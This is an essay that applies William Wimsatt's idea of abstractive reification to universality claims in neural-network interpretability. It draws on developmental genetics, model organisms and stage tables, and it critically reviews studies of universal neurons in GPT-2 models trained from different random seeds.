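# Universality claims in interpretability and the risk of abstractive reification

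## Wimsatt's warning and the claim that neural networks share mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by breaking down its internal computations. Researchers work out what each part of a network responds to and what effect it has, then try to combine the findings into an account of how the network turns input into output. Studying even one network thoroughly takes a great deal of labour, and developers replace their networks often, so findings are much more useful if they carry over to other networks. A universality claim is the claim that they do carry over, because different networks contain the same neurons, features, circuits or algorithms.

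Searching for parts that neural networks have in common risks a mistake that the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt called abstractive reification. Scientists make this mistake when they study only what all cases of some kind share and leave out what makes each case particular. It is the eleventh of twenty biases that Wimsatt (2006) listed in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, all of them biases of scientists who explain systems through their parts. Wimsatt had geneticists and psychologists in mind. Nobody appears to have applied his term to neural networks in print, so using it here extends his idea rather than reporting an existing debate.

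### The entry and its date

Each entry in the list describes a habit of research, and several are worded as instructions. The eleventh is "Observe or model only those things common to all cases; don't record individuating circumstances." Wimsatt files it under observation and experimental design, alongside holding the environment constant and testing a theory only under laboratory conditions. Individuating circumstances are the facts that distinguish one system from the others. For a neural network, they include its training data, its starting weights and any later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished network for a particular purpose).

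Wimsatt says that scientists who work this way lose their sense of natural variation, meaning how much the members of a population differ from one another. They also lose detail that they would need to explain why behaviour varies, or that they could have used to design experiments. For example, if two mice differ in one gene and also in their response to a drug, the pair offers an easy clue to what the gene does, but a laboratory that never recorded the difference cannot use it. Wimsatt's own examples are a contrast between evolutionary and developmental geneticists, which he takes from the biologist Rudolf Raff, and the practice of cognitive developmental psychologists. He says the psychologists tend to look for invariant features of cognition or for major dysfunctions, and design their controls to suppress the ordinary variation between people.

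The term "abstractive reification" probably first appeared after 1980. *Reductionist research strategies and their biases*, a LessWrong post, includes it in a list headed by a chapter that Wimsatt published that year. However, Wimsatt states that heuristics 1–3 and 5–10 of his list first appeared in 1980, which leaves out abstractive reification, number 11. The post also says that its list includes additions from Wimsatt's 2007 book, *Re-Engineering Philosophy for Limited Beings*, and the Raff example under the entry comes from a 1996 work. The book has an appendix on common reductionistic heuristics, and the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews counts the appendices among its new material. The earliest secure date for the term is 2006, although one of the papers Wimsatt published between 1985 and 2002 may contain it.

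### Why the errors run in one direction

Wimsatt deliberately calls the entries both heuristics and biases. He takes the term "heuristic" from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, and uses it to mean a problem-solving procedure that often works. Unlike a strict algorithm correctly applied to true premises, a heuristic does not guarantee a correct conclusion. People use it because the guaranteed procedure would require more time, memory or computation than they have.

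Heuristics are worth studying because their errors are systematic. A heuristic fails in certain classes of cases, and when its errors can have a direction, that direction is predictable. Wimsatt reasons that a heuristic is a kind of mechanism, so someone who understands how it works can predict when it will fail, may see how to repair it, and can sometimes recognise signs of its use in a published result.

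Wimsatt's thinking began with group selection, the hypothesis that natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. Theoreticians who modelled the process kept finding that it had no significant effect. Their models commonly assumed that migrants from all the groups enter one pool and that new groups form by random draws from it. This assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but it also removes the lasting differences between groups that group selection would have to act on. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews writes that it virtually guarantees the negative answer. Anyone who knew about the assumption could have predicted the direction of the models' error before seeing their results.

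Wimsatt argues that researchers who explain a system through its parts tend to underrate the system's environment. They begin by drawing a boundary between the two. Real systems are too complex to study whole, so researchers have to simplify something. Simplifying the system too far would leave no parts to analyse, so they simplify the environment earlier and more severely, by assuming that it is constant, uniform or random.

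Abstractive reification only partly fits that derivation. Wimsatt remarks that it is one of a few entries on his list that can produce a holistic bias as well as a reductionist one, depending on the context. He gives no example of the holistic case, but one is easy to construct. A researcher who describes only what all members of a population do, without examining their internals, will conclude that they all do it the same way, even if their internal mechanisms differ. This researcher ignores facts about the systems' internals rather than their surroundings.

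Each heuristic is also good for some purposes and bad for others. In a footnote on a neighbouring entry, the preference for systems that behave regularly, Wimsatt observes that Mendel studied inheritance using 7 of 22 characters, chosen because they were relatively constant and insensitive to the environment, so he could score them reliably. Mendel probably excluded, without meaning to, traits whose expression depends on interactions between genes. His model ignores such interactions, so the exclusion made it look more plausible than a fuller sample would have. The selection was lucky for finding the rules of inheritance, but it would have been nearly useless for finding out how genes interact.

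Applying a heuristic also replaces the original problem with a related one that is easier to solve, and scientists who solve the easier problem tend to announce that they have solved the original. Wimsatt's example is classical genetics. From Aristotle to about 1900, the problem of heredity covered both how traits pass between generations and how an organism develops them. Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues explained in detail how traits are passed on but did not address how they develop.

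Wimsatt wants scientists to know the biases of such methods and correct for them, rather than give the methods up. One check he recommends is to redraw the boundary of the system, repeat the analysis and compare the results.

### Leaving things out, and calling the remainder the mechanism

Abstractive reification, as the term will serve from here on, has two steps. One is to record or model only what is common to all cases. The other is to declare that the common part is the real mechanism. Wimsatt's published wording covers the recording step alone, and the declaration is a reading of the name. To reify is to treat an abstraction as if it were a thing, and he uses the verb in that spirit for a different entry, where a scientist removes a part, sees what the system then does differently, and takes this for the function of the part. (By that logic, he notes, spark plugs are "sputter suppressors".)

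He also describes something very close to the declaration elsewhere, though not under this name. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, identifies a fallacy in the move from the claim that some way of dividing up a system is especially powerful or revealing to the claim that the entities it yields are all that matters. A table that he adapts from the geneticist Richard Lewontin gives a feeling for the temptation. Take *n* places on the chromosomes, each of which can hold any of *a* variants of a gene. A geneticist who wants to predict evolution at one of these places, and who makes no simplifying assumptions, has to keep track of

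*aⁿ*(*aⁿ* + 1)/2 − 1

quantities. With ten places and two variants that is 524,799. If eggs and sperm unite at random, the number falls to *aⁿ* − 1, here 1,023. If variants at different places also occur together only as often as chance would have it, the number falls to *n*(*a* − 1), which is 10. And if genes at different places do not interact in their effects, a single quantity is enough.

At the end of this sequence, the population looks like a collection of independent genes because the assumptions introduced that independence. The genes then seem to be the real units and everything else secondary. Wimsatt grants that such a division may reveal a great deal, but adds that it may consist of "the right cuts for the wrong question". He thinks the same pattern explains the early overstatements about the Human Genome Project, which its organisers later had to broaden, partly by adding comparisons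 between species to find out what varies.

Either step can occur without the other. A researcher may record only what several systems share, say so, and claim nothing about the rest. This loses information but makes no false claim. A researcher may also have a full record of how the systems differ and still claim that only the shared part matters. Better records would fix the omission but not the overstatement, which requires a narrower conclusion.

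### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and transforms the lists layer by layer, until the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The network's weights are the fixed numbers that govern these transformations, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text.

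Training starts from random weights and adjusts them. A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, most importantly the starting weights. Two networks with the same design and training data but different seeds start and finish with different weights. Comparing them is the clearest way to see how chance alone affects a network's internals.

A neuron is one unit in a layer and outputs a single number for each token. It only loosely resembles a nerve cell. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers collect the inputs that produce its highest outputs and look for what those inputs share. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as text in French. Many respond to several things with no obvious connection, which is why much of the field has moved from studying neurons to studying features.

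A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. If a layer has a thousand neurons, their outputs for one token define a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a set of proportions among the outputs of many neurons. This explains why some neurons respond to several unrelated inputs. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition, if only a few features are active at once and their directions interfere little with each other.

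A circuit is a set of model components and the connections between them that together carry out a task. The components may be neurons or features. In language models they are often attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers test what a component does in two ways. In ablation, they remove or neutralise the component and check what the model can no longer do. In steering, they add a direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, and observe how the output changes.

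If features are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, someone has to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Write *x* for the activations at one token. The SAE approximates them as

*x* ≈ *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

where *c* is a constant, each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f* is a strength that is zero or positive. The number of entries *m* is typically many times the number of dimensions of *x*. In the standard early design, training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so that only a small number of entries describe any one token.

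Each entry is a dictionary feature, a term best kept distinct from "feature" alone. The training objective rewards a close approximation with few active entries. It doesn't measure whether the model uses the directions, so a dictionary feature may or may not match something the model's behaviour depends on. Ablation and steering are the usual ways to test this.

### The universality claim

In *Zoom In*, an essay on networks that classify images, Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed three claims as a basis for the field, all of which they called speculative. The first two were that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that weights connect features into circuits. In one network, for example, they traced a car detector to detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, and found that it responds to windows towards the top and wheels at the bottom. The third claim, universality,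 was that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

Their evidence for universality was thinner than for their other claims, and they did not hide this. It consisted mainly of a few simple features that recurred in several image networks of different design, such as detectors for curves and for places where fine texture borders on a smooth area. Few people would have thought to look for the second feature. But one would expect simple visual features to recur the most, since almost any network that classifies photographs has some use for curves. Their recurrence is therefore weak evidence that networks share anything more elaborate.

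Olah and colleagues wrote that if the claim holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, and work on one network would help them understand others. If it is mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others have to be learned afresh.

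In Wimsatt's terms, this is an argument about saving effort. Looking for what networks share takes less work than studying each from scratch, which is an excellent reason to try it but no evidence that it gives the right answer for any particular network. However, a universality claim is a hypothesis about what exists, and someone who holds it can still record every difference between two networks, so the claim is not in itself a case of abstractive reification. The hypothesis could even be true of many parts while the parts that networks don't share determine the behaviour people care about.

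### Four things that networks might share

"The same mechanism" can mean several things. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024), a study of models that differ in their random seeds, distinguishes functional, algorithmic, representational and implementation universality. To see how these differ, suppose that two language models complete computer code and both always close brackets in the right places.

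If two models give the same outputs for the same inputs involving brackets, they share a function, at least for that task. To share an algorithm, they would have to reach those outputs by the same procedure. Both might keep a running count of open brackets, adding one at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket. But one might instead look back through the text for the latest unclosed bracket. To share a representation, they would have to encode the relevant quantity in the same way, for instance as a direction along which the activations move further as the nesting deepens. To share an implementation, they would have to match in their individual components, so that each model has, say, one neuron whose output rises with the count.

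Evidence for one of these does not settle the others. Models can produce identical outputs with either way of handling brackets. Models with matching components can also follow different procedures. For example, two models could each contain a neuron that tracks nesting depth, but only one might rely on it to close brackets, while the other might use it for indentation.

The distinction also supports people who look for shared structure. Two models might use the same counting procedure but store the count in different neurons. A researcher who describes the procedure and leaves out the neurons discards individuating circumstances, but nothing that affects where the models place brackets. Wimsatt worried about losing detail "necessary to explain variability in behavior". If the models behave the same way, or if the discarded differences do not contribute to the variation in their behaviour,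 the omission is ordinary abstraction and nobody should object to it.

People who deploy or regulate a model mostly want to know why that model does what it does. Problems arise when researchers switch, without anyone noticing, to asking what models of this kind have in common. That question is easier in some respects, since a researcher can answer it with whatever happens to match. But the answer explains a particular model's behaviour only if the parts that model doesn't share with the others make no difference to that behaviour. Researchers can test this by ablating the shared part and seeing how much of the behaviour survives, or by ablating what is peculiar to one model and seeing what changes.

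Such tests also need care, as the spark plug illustrates. Wimsatt, drawing on the psychologist Richard Gregory, warns that what a system stops doing after a lesion may be only the most obvious effect of the damage, not the most important one. Even when a researcher has correctly identified a part's function, the part commonly depends on activity in other parts to perform it. Two networks with matching parts can still differ in that surrounding activity.

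## Developmental genetics and its model organisms

Wimsatt illustrates abstractive reification, the habit of recording only what all cases share, by contrasting two groups of geneticists. Evolutionary geneticists study genetic differences within a species, because natural selection depends on these differences. Developmental geneticists study how genes direct the growth of an embryo, and according to *Reductionism and its heuristics* they looked only at genes that do not vary within the species. Wimsatt takes the contrast from Rudolf Raff's *The Shape of Life* (1996), a book about the evolution of animal body plans.

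The developmental geneticists' choice probably owed a lot to their methods. To find genes that matter to an embryo, researchers often damage genes at random in laboratory animals and look for offspring that develop abnormally. A mutation that removes half of a fly larva's segments kills it, so such variants are rare in nature. The genes that do the most damage when broken therefore tend to have little natural variation with visible effects.

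This made the two sets of results hard to join. To explain how the fins of some ancient fish evolved into legs, for example, a biologist needs to know about variants of the genes that build fins, because selection can only favour variants that already exist. Developmental geneticists knew of such genes but had not recorded their natural variants, while evolutionary geneticists had recorded plenty of variants without knowing what most of them did in an embryo. According to Moczek and colleagues (2015), evolutionary models based on the transmission of genes became good at predicting how selection sorts existing variation, but they generally could not explain how complex new traits emerge, or under what conditions.

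### How development dropped out of evolutionary theory

*Evolution of Developmental Decisions and Morphogenesis*, an article in a supplement to the journal *Development*, dates the split between the fields to about 1900. Until then, embryologists had compared embryos to reconstruct the ancestry of animals. They then turned to experiments on what controls development.

Genetics separated from the study of development soon afterwards. William Bateson, William Castle and Richard Goldschmidt, the best-known critics of Thomas Hunt Morgan's work on inheritance in fruit flies, all tried to restore some developmental role to the hereditary factors. Wimsatt credits Hermann Muller with settling the matter in 1922 by pointing out that mutations which disrupt the organism in radically different ways pass to its offspring equally well. A gene must therefore reach the next generation by a different route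 from the one by which it affects the body, so geneticists could study inheritance without waiting for an account of development.

Muller's argument justified leaving development out of a theory of inheritance, but not out of a theory of evolution. Biologists largely left it out of evolutionary theory too when they combined Darwin's ideas with genetics in the following decades. Raff (2000), in *Evo-devo*, explains that evolutionary theory needs to include development because each generation has to develop afresh, so adult form can evolve only through changes in development.

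A 2012 blog post, *The problem with evo devo*, reproduces with some modifications a table from Raff's 1996 book comparing the habits of evolutionary and developmental biologists. Under "variation", it lists "Diversity & change" for evolutionary biologists and "Universality & constancy" for developmental biologists. It gives evolution a time scale of ten to a billion years, and development one of a few seconds to about five weeks. The contrast is schematic, since a human pregnancy lasts longer than five weeks, but it gives an idea of how little the two groups had to talk about.

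### Tables of normal stages

Developmental biologists built the preference for constancy into basic tools such as the table of normal stages, which divides a species' development into numbered steps and describes a typical embryo at each one. To make a table, embryologists raise embryos under stable conditions, choose visible landmarks, such as the first appearance of a limb, and decide where each stage begins. Other researchers then match their own embryos to the descriptions.

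The African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, shows why biologists use tables of numbered developmental stages. How fast its embryos develop depends on water temperature, which varies between laboratories and during the day. "Twenty hours after fertilisation" can therefore describe embryos of quite different maturity, whereas a stage number refers to the same point in development everywhere. *Normal Table of Xenopus development* calls such tables essential for comparing results and repeating experiments. Twenty-eight specialists from nine countries worked on the standard table for this frog, which Pieter Nieuwkoop and Job Faber edited in 1956.

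Anyone who makes such a table has to prefer landmarks that vary little. For human embryos, specialists use the Carnegie stages, which go back to 1914, when Franklin Mall sorted 266 embryos into 14 stages. *Discrepancies in Embryonic Staging* explains that the system gives more weight to an embryo's form than to its length or its number of somites (blocks of tissue that later form vertebrae and muscle), because those vary too much. This is a sensible way to make a reliable table, but it also makes development look less variable than it is.

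*Idealization in evolutionary developmental investigation* (Love, 2010) classes normal stages as idealisations, descriptions that deliberately depart from features scientists know to exist. One feature they leave out is phenotypic plasticity, the capacity of one set of genes to produce different bodies in different environments. Caterpillars of the American peppered moth, for example, can be green on willow and brown on birch. A biologist who raised them only on willow could produce an accurate table of stages for green caterpillars without ever seeing a brown one.

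The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Developmental Biology* entry describes how this omission sometimes leads researchers to conclude that plasticity is unimportant in development. The makers of a table keep the environment within narrow limits, so plasticity has little chance to appear, and they smooth over much of the remaining variation by judging what a typical embryo looks like. Researchers who work from the table therefore see little plasticity, but they have no evidence either way about its importance, because nobody has varied the environment and measured the result.

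### Fast-growing animals and Mendel's peas

The choice of species adds to the problem. A model organism is a species that biologists study intensively in the hope that the findings will apply to others. Ankeny and Leonelli, in *Model Organisms* (2020), cite a US National Institutes of Health list of thirteen, including the mouse, the zebrafish, the fruit fly and baker's yeast. Such species typically breed easily and in large numbers, and researchers have standardised them. The hope of generalising can be very broad, as when the biologist Jonathan Slack writes that researchers use a model animal "as an example of how all animals develop" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Developmental Biology*).

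Short generation times and rapid development correlate closely with low plasticity, or insensitivity to the environment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which cites a 1995 paper by the biologist Jessica Bolker. A laboratory that picks a species for its rapid development is therefore likely to get one with low plasticity, even unintentionally. Breeding the animals in captivity may reduce their variation further, although inbreeding can also increase it. If several model organisms show little plasticity, this is weak evidence about animals in general, because biologists chose all of them for traits that accompany low plasticity.

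Mendel's peas have the same weakness on a smaller scale, if Wimsatt is right that the stable characters Mendel kept left out interactions between genes. Suppose two plants each carry a dominant and a recessive version of each of two genes, and the genes are inherited independently. If each gene controls a separate trait, crossing the plants produces offspring with the four combinations of traits in the ratio 9:3:3:1. But if both genes affect the same trait, which appears only in plants with a dominant version of each, the last three groups look alike and the ratio is 9:7. Flower colour in sweet peas can follow this pattern. A breeder who has kept only traits that no other gene disturbs will never see the 9:7 ratio, and will find the simpler theory confirmed every time.

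Wimsatt also thinks that Mendel probably chose traits in which one version completely dominates the other, because intermediate hybrids are easier to misclassify. Mendel recognised that dominance had exceptions, but decades later Bateson spoke of it as a law. Geneticists now treat it as a matter of degree. On this account, Mendel simplified to get clear results, and Bateson, who inherited the simplification, overstated how generally it held.

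### What the search for constancy found

The preference for universality and constancy also led to major discoveries. In the 1980s, biologists found that the Hox genes, which help lay out a fly's body from head to tail, have close relatives in mice. In both animals, the order of these genes along the chromosome largely matches the order of the body regions they affect. Wimsatt notes the irony that this correspondence overturned one of Morgan's more careful claims, that a gene's position has no special relation to any part of the body. The discovery also helped launch evolutionary developmental biology, or evo-devo, which set out to reunite the study of embryos with the study of evolution. Biologists who studied only variation within a species would have had little reason to compare flies with mice.

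Very different structures can depend on shared genes to develop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of the fruit fly heart, which has only one type of cardiac cell and none of the chambers of a vertebrate heart, but depends on a version of the same gene. The entry also describes how the same structure can form in different ways. All vertebrates form a neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, but amphibians make it by folding a sheet of tissue and most bony fish by hollowing out a solid block. The presence of a neural tube is therefore not enough to infer how a particular vertebrate forms it.

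Some critics also complain that model organisms take funding and attention away from other species. Ankeny and Leonelli reply that data on publication patterns tend not to support this, citing a study that Ankeny co-wrote. Even if they are right, this does not show whether the favoured species are representative.

### Bringing variation back

Evo-devo kept its model organisms and stage tables and added to them. To reveal variation that these can hide, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recommends studying less standard species, whose variation nobody has yet bred out or smoothed over, and drawing up more tables for the same species from different landmarks. Every table holds something fixed and so hides some variation, but a table based on one set of organs can reveal variation that a table based on another set hides. The tables will not always fit together, and making them takes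 money and labour.

Research on dung beetles shows what biologists can gain from studying variation. In some species, well-fed male larvae become adults with long horns, while poorly fed ones grow short horns or none. Researchers concentrated on how horns vary within and between related species, rather than dividing one species' development into standard stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts their work among the most persuasive evidence that plasticity matters in evolution.

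A list of features common to all male beetles would leave out the horns, and so would give no sign of the process that links food to growth. Hill, Pfennig and Pfennig, in *Assessment and the regulation of adaptive phenotypic plasticity*, argue that such a process generally begins with assessment, when the animal gathers information about its environment and its own condition before responding. Males with and without horns may well share this process, even though it gives them different bodies. If so, biologists would have to record how the beetles differ before they could find the process they share.

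### Idealisation and typological thinking

For most of the twentieth century, evolutionary biologists had a different complaint about colleagues who stressed development. Their charge was typological thinking, which means describing a group by an ideal form and treating variation among its members as mere departures from it. *Development and Evolution* traces the charge to these colleagues' very limited interest in variation within a species and their focus on what large groups of animals have in common.

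The philosopher Tim Lewens has asked what, if anything, is wrong with typological thinking. In embryology, there is often nothing wrong with it. It is reasonable to ask why all vertebrates have a neural tube, and the differences between one frog and another seldom bear on the answer. Typological thinking becomes a problem when biologists use a description of the type to answer a question about how individuals differ.

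Love, too, credits idealisation with both strengths and weaknesses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, biologists make new stage tables for new purposes and use them alongside the old ones, rather than gradually correcting the old ones. A stage table therefore can't be defended as a rough draft that later research will make more realistic, and the difference between a useful idealisation and a reified one must lie in the conclusions that people draw from it.

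A fair test of a conclusion is whether it would survive if the omitted variation turned out to be large. Suppose a laboratory treats half its frog embryos with a drug, compares them with untreated ones at the same stage, and finds that the drug stops the eyes from forming. That result holds for those frogs under those conditions, even if frogs in warmer ponds develop quite differently. But suppose the laboratory also concludes, because its embryos all look much the same, that temperature has little effect on how frogs develop. The laboratory kept temperature constant, so it would have to raise embryos at several temperatures before it had any evidence for this second conclusion.

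## Universal neurons in GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds

If language models differ only in their random seeds, a neuron that appears in all of them is probably a result of their shared design or data rather than chance. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues made what appears to be the first large search for such neurons in language models, using a method adapted from earlier work on other kinds of network. They deliberately chose models that differ only in seed, which makes shared neurons more likely. Models that also differ in size, design or training data should have less in common, so the share of neurons that recur across seeds is a rough upper bound on the share that would recur across those models.

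Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with copies of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Other researchers had trained five copies of each of two sizes, GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, each from a different random seed. They also repeated the search on Pythia-160M, one of a family of models built for research. All of these models are very small by current standards, with 160 to 410 million weights.

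### Matching each neuron to a partner

Gurnee and colleagues looked for pairs of neurons, one in each of two models, that respond to the same inputs. They ran the five models, labelled *a* to *e*, on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then computed the correlation between the outputs of every neuron in model *a* and every neuron in each of the other four. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' outputs rise and fall in exact proportion, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. For each neuron in model *a*, they kept the most correlated neuron from any layer of each other model.

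GPT2-medium has 98,304 neurons, so the best match among them for a neuron in another model will look fairly good by chance. To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's outputs by a matrix of random numbers, which is approximately a rotation. Each entry in the rotated layer is a random mixture of all that layer's neurons. The mixtures carry the same information as the neurons, but no single mixture has a special role. If a neuron in model *a* matches a real neuron in the other model much better than it matches any mixture, then both models probably have an individual neuron that does the same job.

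Write *r*ₘ for a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in model *m*, and *s*ₘ for its highest correlation with any entry in the rotated version of model *m*. The excess correlation of the neuron is the average difference over the set *M* of other models:

*ϱ* = (1/|*M*|) Σₘ (*r*ₘ − *s*ₘ)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a neuron in model *a* responds to commas. Its best matches in models *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* have correlations of 0.86, 0.81, 0.78 and 0.83, and its best matches in the rotated versions have correlations of 0.24, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.21. The differences are 0.62, 0.59, 0.53 and 0.62, and their average, the excess correlation, is 0.59. Gurnee and colleagues would count this neuron as universal because its excess correlation is above 0.5.

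Because the score is an average, a neuron with highly correlated partners in three models and none in the fourth could also pass. This seems uncommon. Among neurons that passed in GPT2-medium, the correlation with the best partner was on average only 0.105 higher in the model with the closest match than in the model with the poorest.

### How many neurons passed

In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed. Gurnee and colleagues give the share as 1.23%, but it is actually 1.27%. The count and the stated percentage are both unchanged in the version that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in June 2024. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion. The reported shares for the other two models are 1.26% for Pythia-160M and 4.16% for GPT2-small.

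The choice of threshold affects the count more than the rounding does. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled reason to choose 0.5, and the published version adds a graph of how the count changes with the threshold. In a later study of GPT2-small, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that late in training 11.33% of neurons passed at 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6, so most neurons had no close partner at any of these thresholds. They compared models in pairs instead of averaging over four, which may be partly why their figure at 0.5 is higher than Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16%.

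GPT2-small is the outlier. By the stated percentages, it has about 1,530 universal neurons, more than GPT2-medium, although GPT2-medium has nearly three times as many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but they leave the question open because answering it would require larger models trained from several seeds. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT2-small, but its share of universal neurons is close to GPT2-medium's.

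### What the universal neurons respond to

The outputs of universal neurons are usually near zero and occasionally very high, as one would expect from neurons that each respond to one specific thing. The inputs to other neurons mostly follow a bell curve. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Training penalised large weights in these models, so a neuron that keeps them presumably improves the model's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

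Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons into families by inspecting many by hand and then writing several hundred automatic tests. Each test measures how much of the variation in a neuron's output is explained by a simple property of the text, such as whether the token contains a digit. Each neuron in the most common family responds to one particular word or part of a word. Neurons in one subfamily respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. 18 of the 26 letters have at least one such neuron. Neurons in other families respond to the previous token, to a token's position in the text, to grammatical properties such as negation, or to topics such as medicine or places in Japan.

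Many universal neurons also have near-duplicates in their own model. GPT2-medium has 105 that respond to the beginning-of-text marker. Gurnee and colleagues consider several explanations. One is that the average of the duplicates is more reliable than any single neuron. Another is that the duplicates respond similarly to common inputs but also respond to different sets of rarer ones.

If the second explanation is true, it limits what a high correlation can show. Suppose two neurons respond equally strongly to commas, and one of them also responds to chemical formulas, which are a thousand times rarer in the text. Their correlation would still be above 0.999. A match therefore doesn't guarantee that two neurons do the same thing in every context, and the difference may matter when the model processes a chemistry paper.

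### Testing what neurons do

A neuron affects the model by adding a multiple of its output weights, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations that later layers receive. Gurnee and colleagues used these weights to study what neurons do as well as what activates them. Some neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower the probability of such a set. Neurons that raise probabilities become steadily more common from about halfway through the network, but near the end the balance shifts sharply towards neurons that lower them. This pattern is consistent across all five seeds of GPT2-medium, and it largely holds in five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights. The pattern describes how many neurons of each type a layer contains, so models can share it without having matching individual neurons.

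Gurnee and colleagues also ran causal tests, but on fewer neurons. One neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium has large output weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. They suspected it worked through layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations to a standard size before the model computes its probabilities. If a neuron adds a large amount in a direction that no token's score depends on, the rescaling shrinks everything else, and the probabilities become more even. To test this, they fixed the neuron's output at a series of values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising the output made the model less certain but left the ranking of the correct next token mostly unchanged. They called the neuron an entropy neuron, after the standard measure of uncertainty in a probability distribution.

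They also found neurons that can switch off an attention head. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among the earlier tokens, and attention given to the marker at the beginning of the text typically contributes almost nothing to the head's output. In one case, when they removed the contribution of a neuron in layer 4 to a head in layer 5, the head gave less attention to the marker and had a larger effect.

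These experiments show that such neurons can have the proposed effects in the models tested. They are weaker evidence for universality, because Gurnee and colleagues found the neurons through their weights, not by matching them with neurons in models trained from other seeds, and intervened in only one seed of each model. They also caution that forcing the entropy neuron to a fixed value doesn't prove that the model uses it as a general way to express uncertainty, and they noticed cases where a higher output made the model more certain.

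### Are shared neurons more fundamental?

Gurnee and colleagues justify their search by arguing that if features and circuits are universal, this suggests a strategy for discovering the important ones: "look for that which is universal." Even if only some are universal, they add, those that models share "are likely to be more fundamental", and researchers should prioritize them.

The strategy succeeded at finding neurons that people can interpret. It needed no labels or prior guesses about what the neurons would respond to, and the neurons it found fall into recognisable families. However, Gurnee and colleagues developed their tests by inspecting neurons that had already passed, so the tests were likely to suit those neurons. An interpretable neuron is also not necessarily an important one. Large weights are some evidence of importance, but Gurnee and colleagues found most of the neurons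 with the largest weights in GPT2-medium relatively uninteresting. Most of these responded to the beginning of the text.

Nandan and colleagues tested the importance of universal neurons more directly, through ablation. They set the outputs of these neurons in GPT2-small to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed, and did the same for non-universal neurons. Removing the universal neurons, about 5% of the total, changed the predictions substantially, while removing the non-universal ones changed them very little. They conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

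A defender of the strategy would hope for this result, but it is surprisingly strong. Nandan and colleagues describe the second group as all the non-universal neurons. Taken literally, this means they removed about 95% of the model's neurons and its predictions barely changed. They also call this group the control neurons and don't give its size in the text. If it was a sample about as large as the universal group, the result is much easier to believe, but we would learn little from it about what the other 95% do together. The effect was also far larger in the first layer than in any other. Neurons that respond to single words are concentrated in the first two layers, and Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons supplement the model's basic representation of each token. Damage at that stage would affect everything the model computes afterwards.

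The measure is also too coarse to detect a mechanism that matters only occasionally, because Nandan and colleagues averaged the change in loss over a large body of ordinary text. Suppose that a group of neurons affects one token in 100,000, and that removing it cuts the probability of the right answer there from 90% to 1%. The loss on that token (the negative natural logarithm of the probability) rises by about 4.5, but the average loss rises by only 0.000045. These neurons would count as unimportant by this measure, even if the token were the name of a drug in a medical answer and mattered a great deal to the user.

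"Fundamental" can mean that a model needs a component for almost everything, or that the component explains some behaviour of interest, and one doesn't imply the other. For example, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a few attention heads in the larger Llama and Qwen models that matter for many tasks, and calls them universal in that sense. Ablating them often makes a model repeat itself or produce nonsense instead of simply getting answers wrong. But because these heads matter for all the tasks, they cannot explain what is special about how a model does arithmetic, and the researchers filter them out before looking for the heads specific to each task.

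### The neurons without partners

The search showed only that each of the remaining 95–99% of neurons failed to match any single neuron in the other models closely enough to count as universal. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim more than this, and they list as a limitation that their work "ignores the vast majority of overall network computation". They also take the low percentages of universal neurons as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

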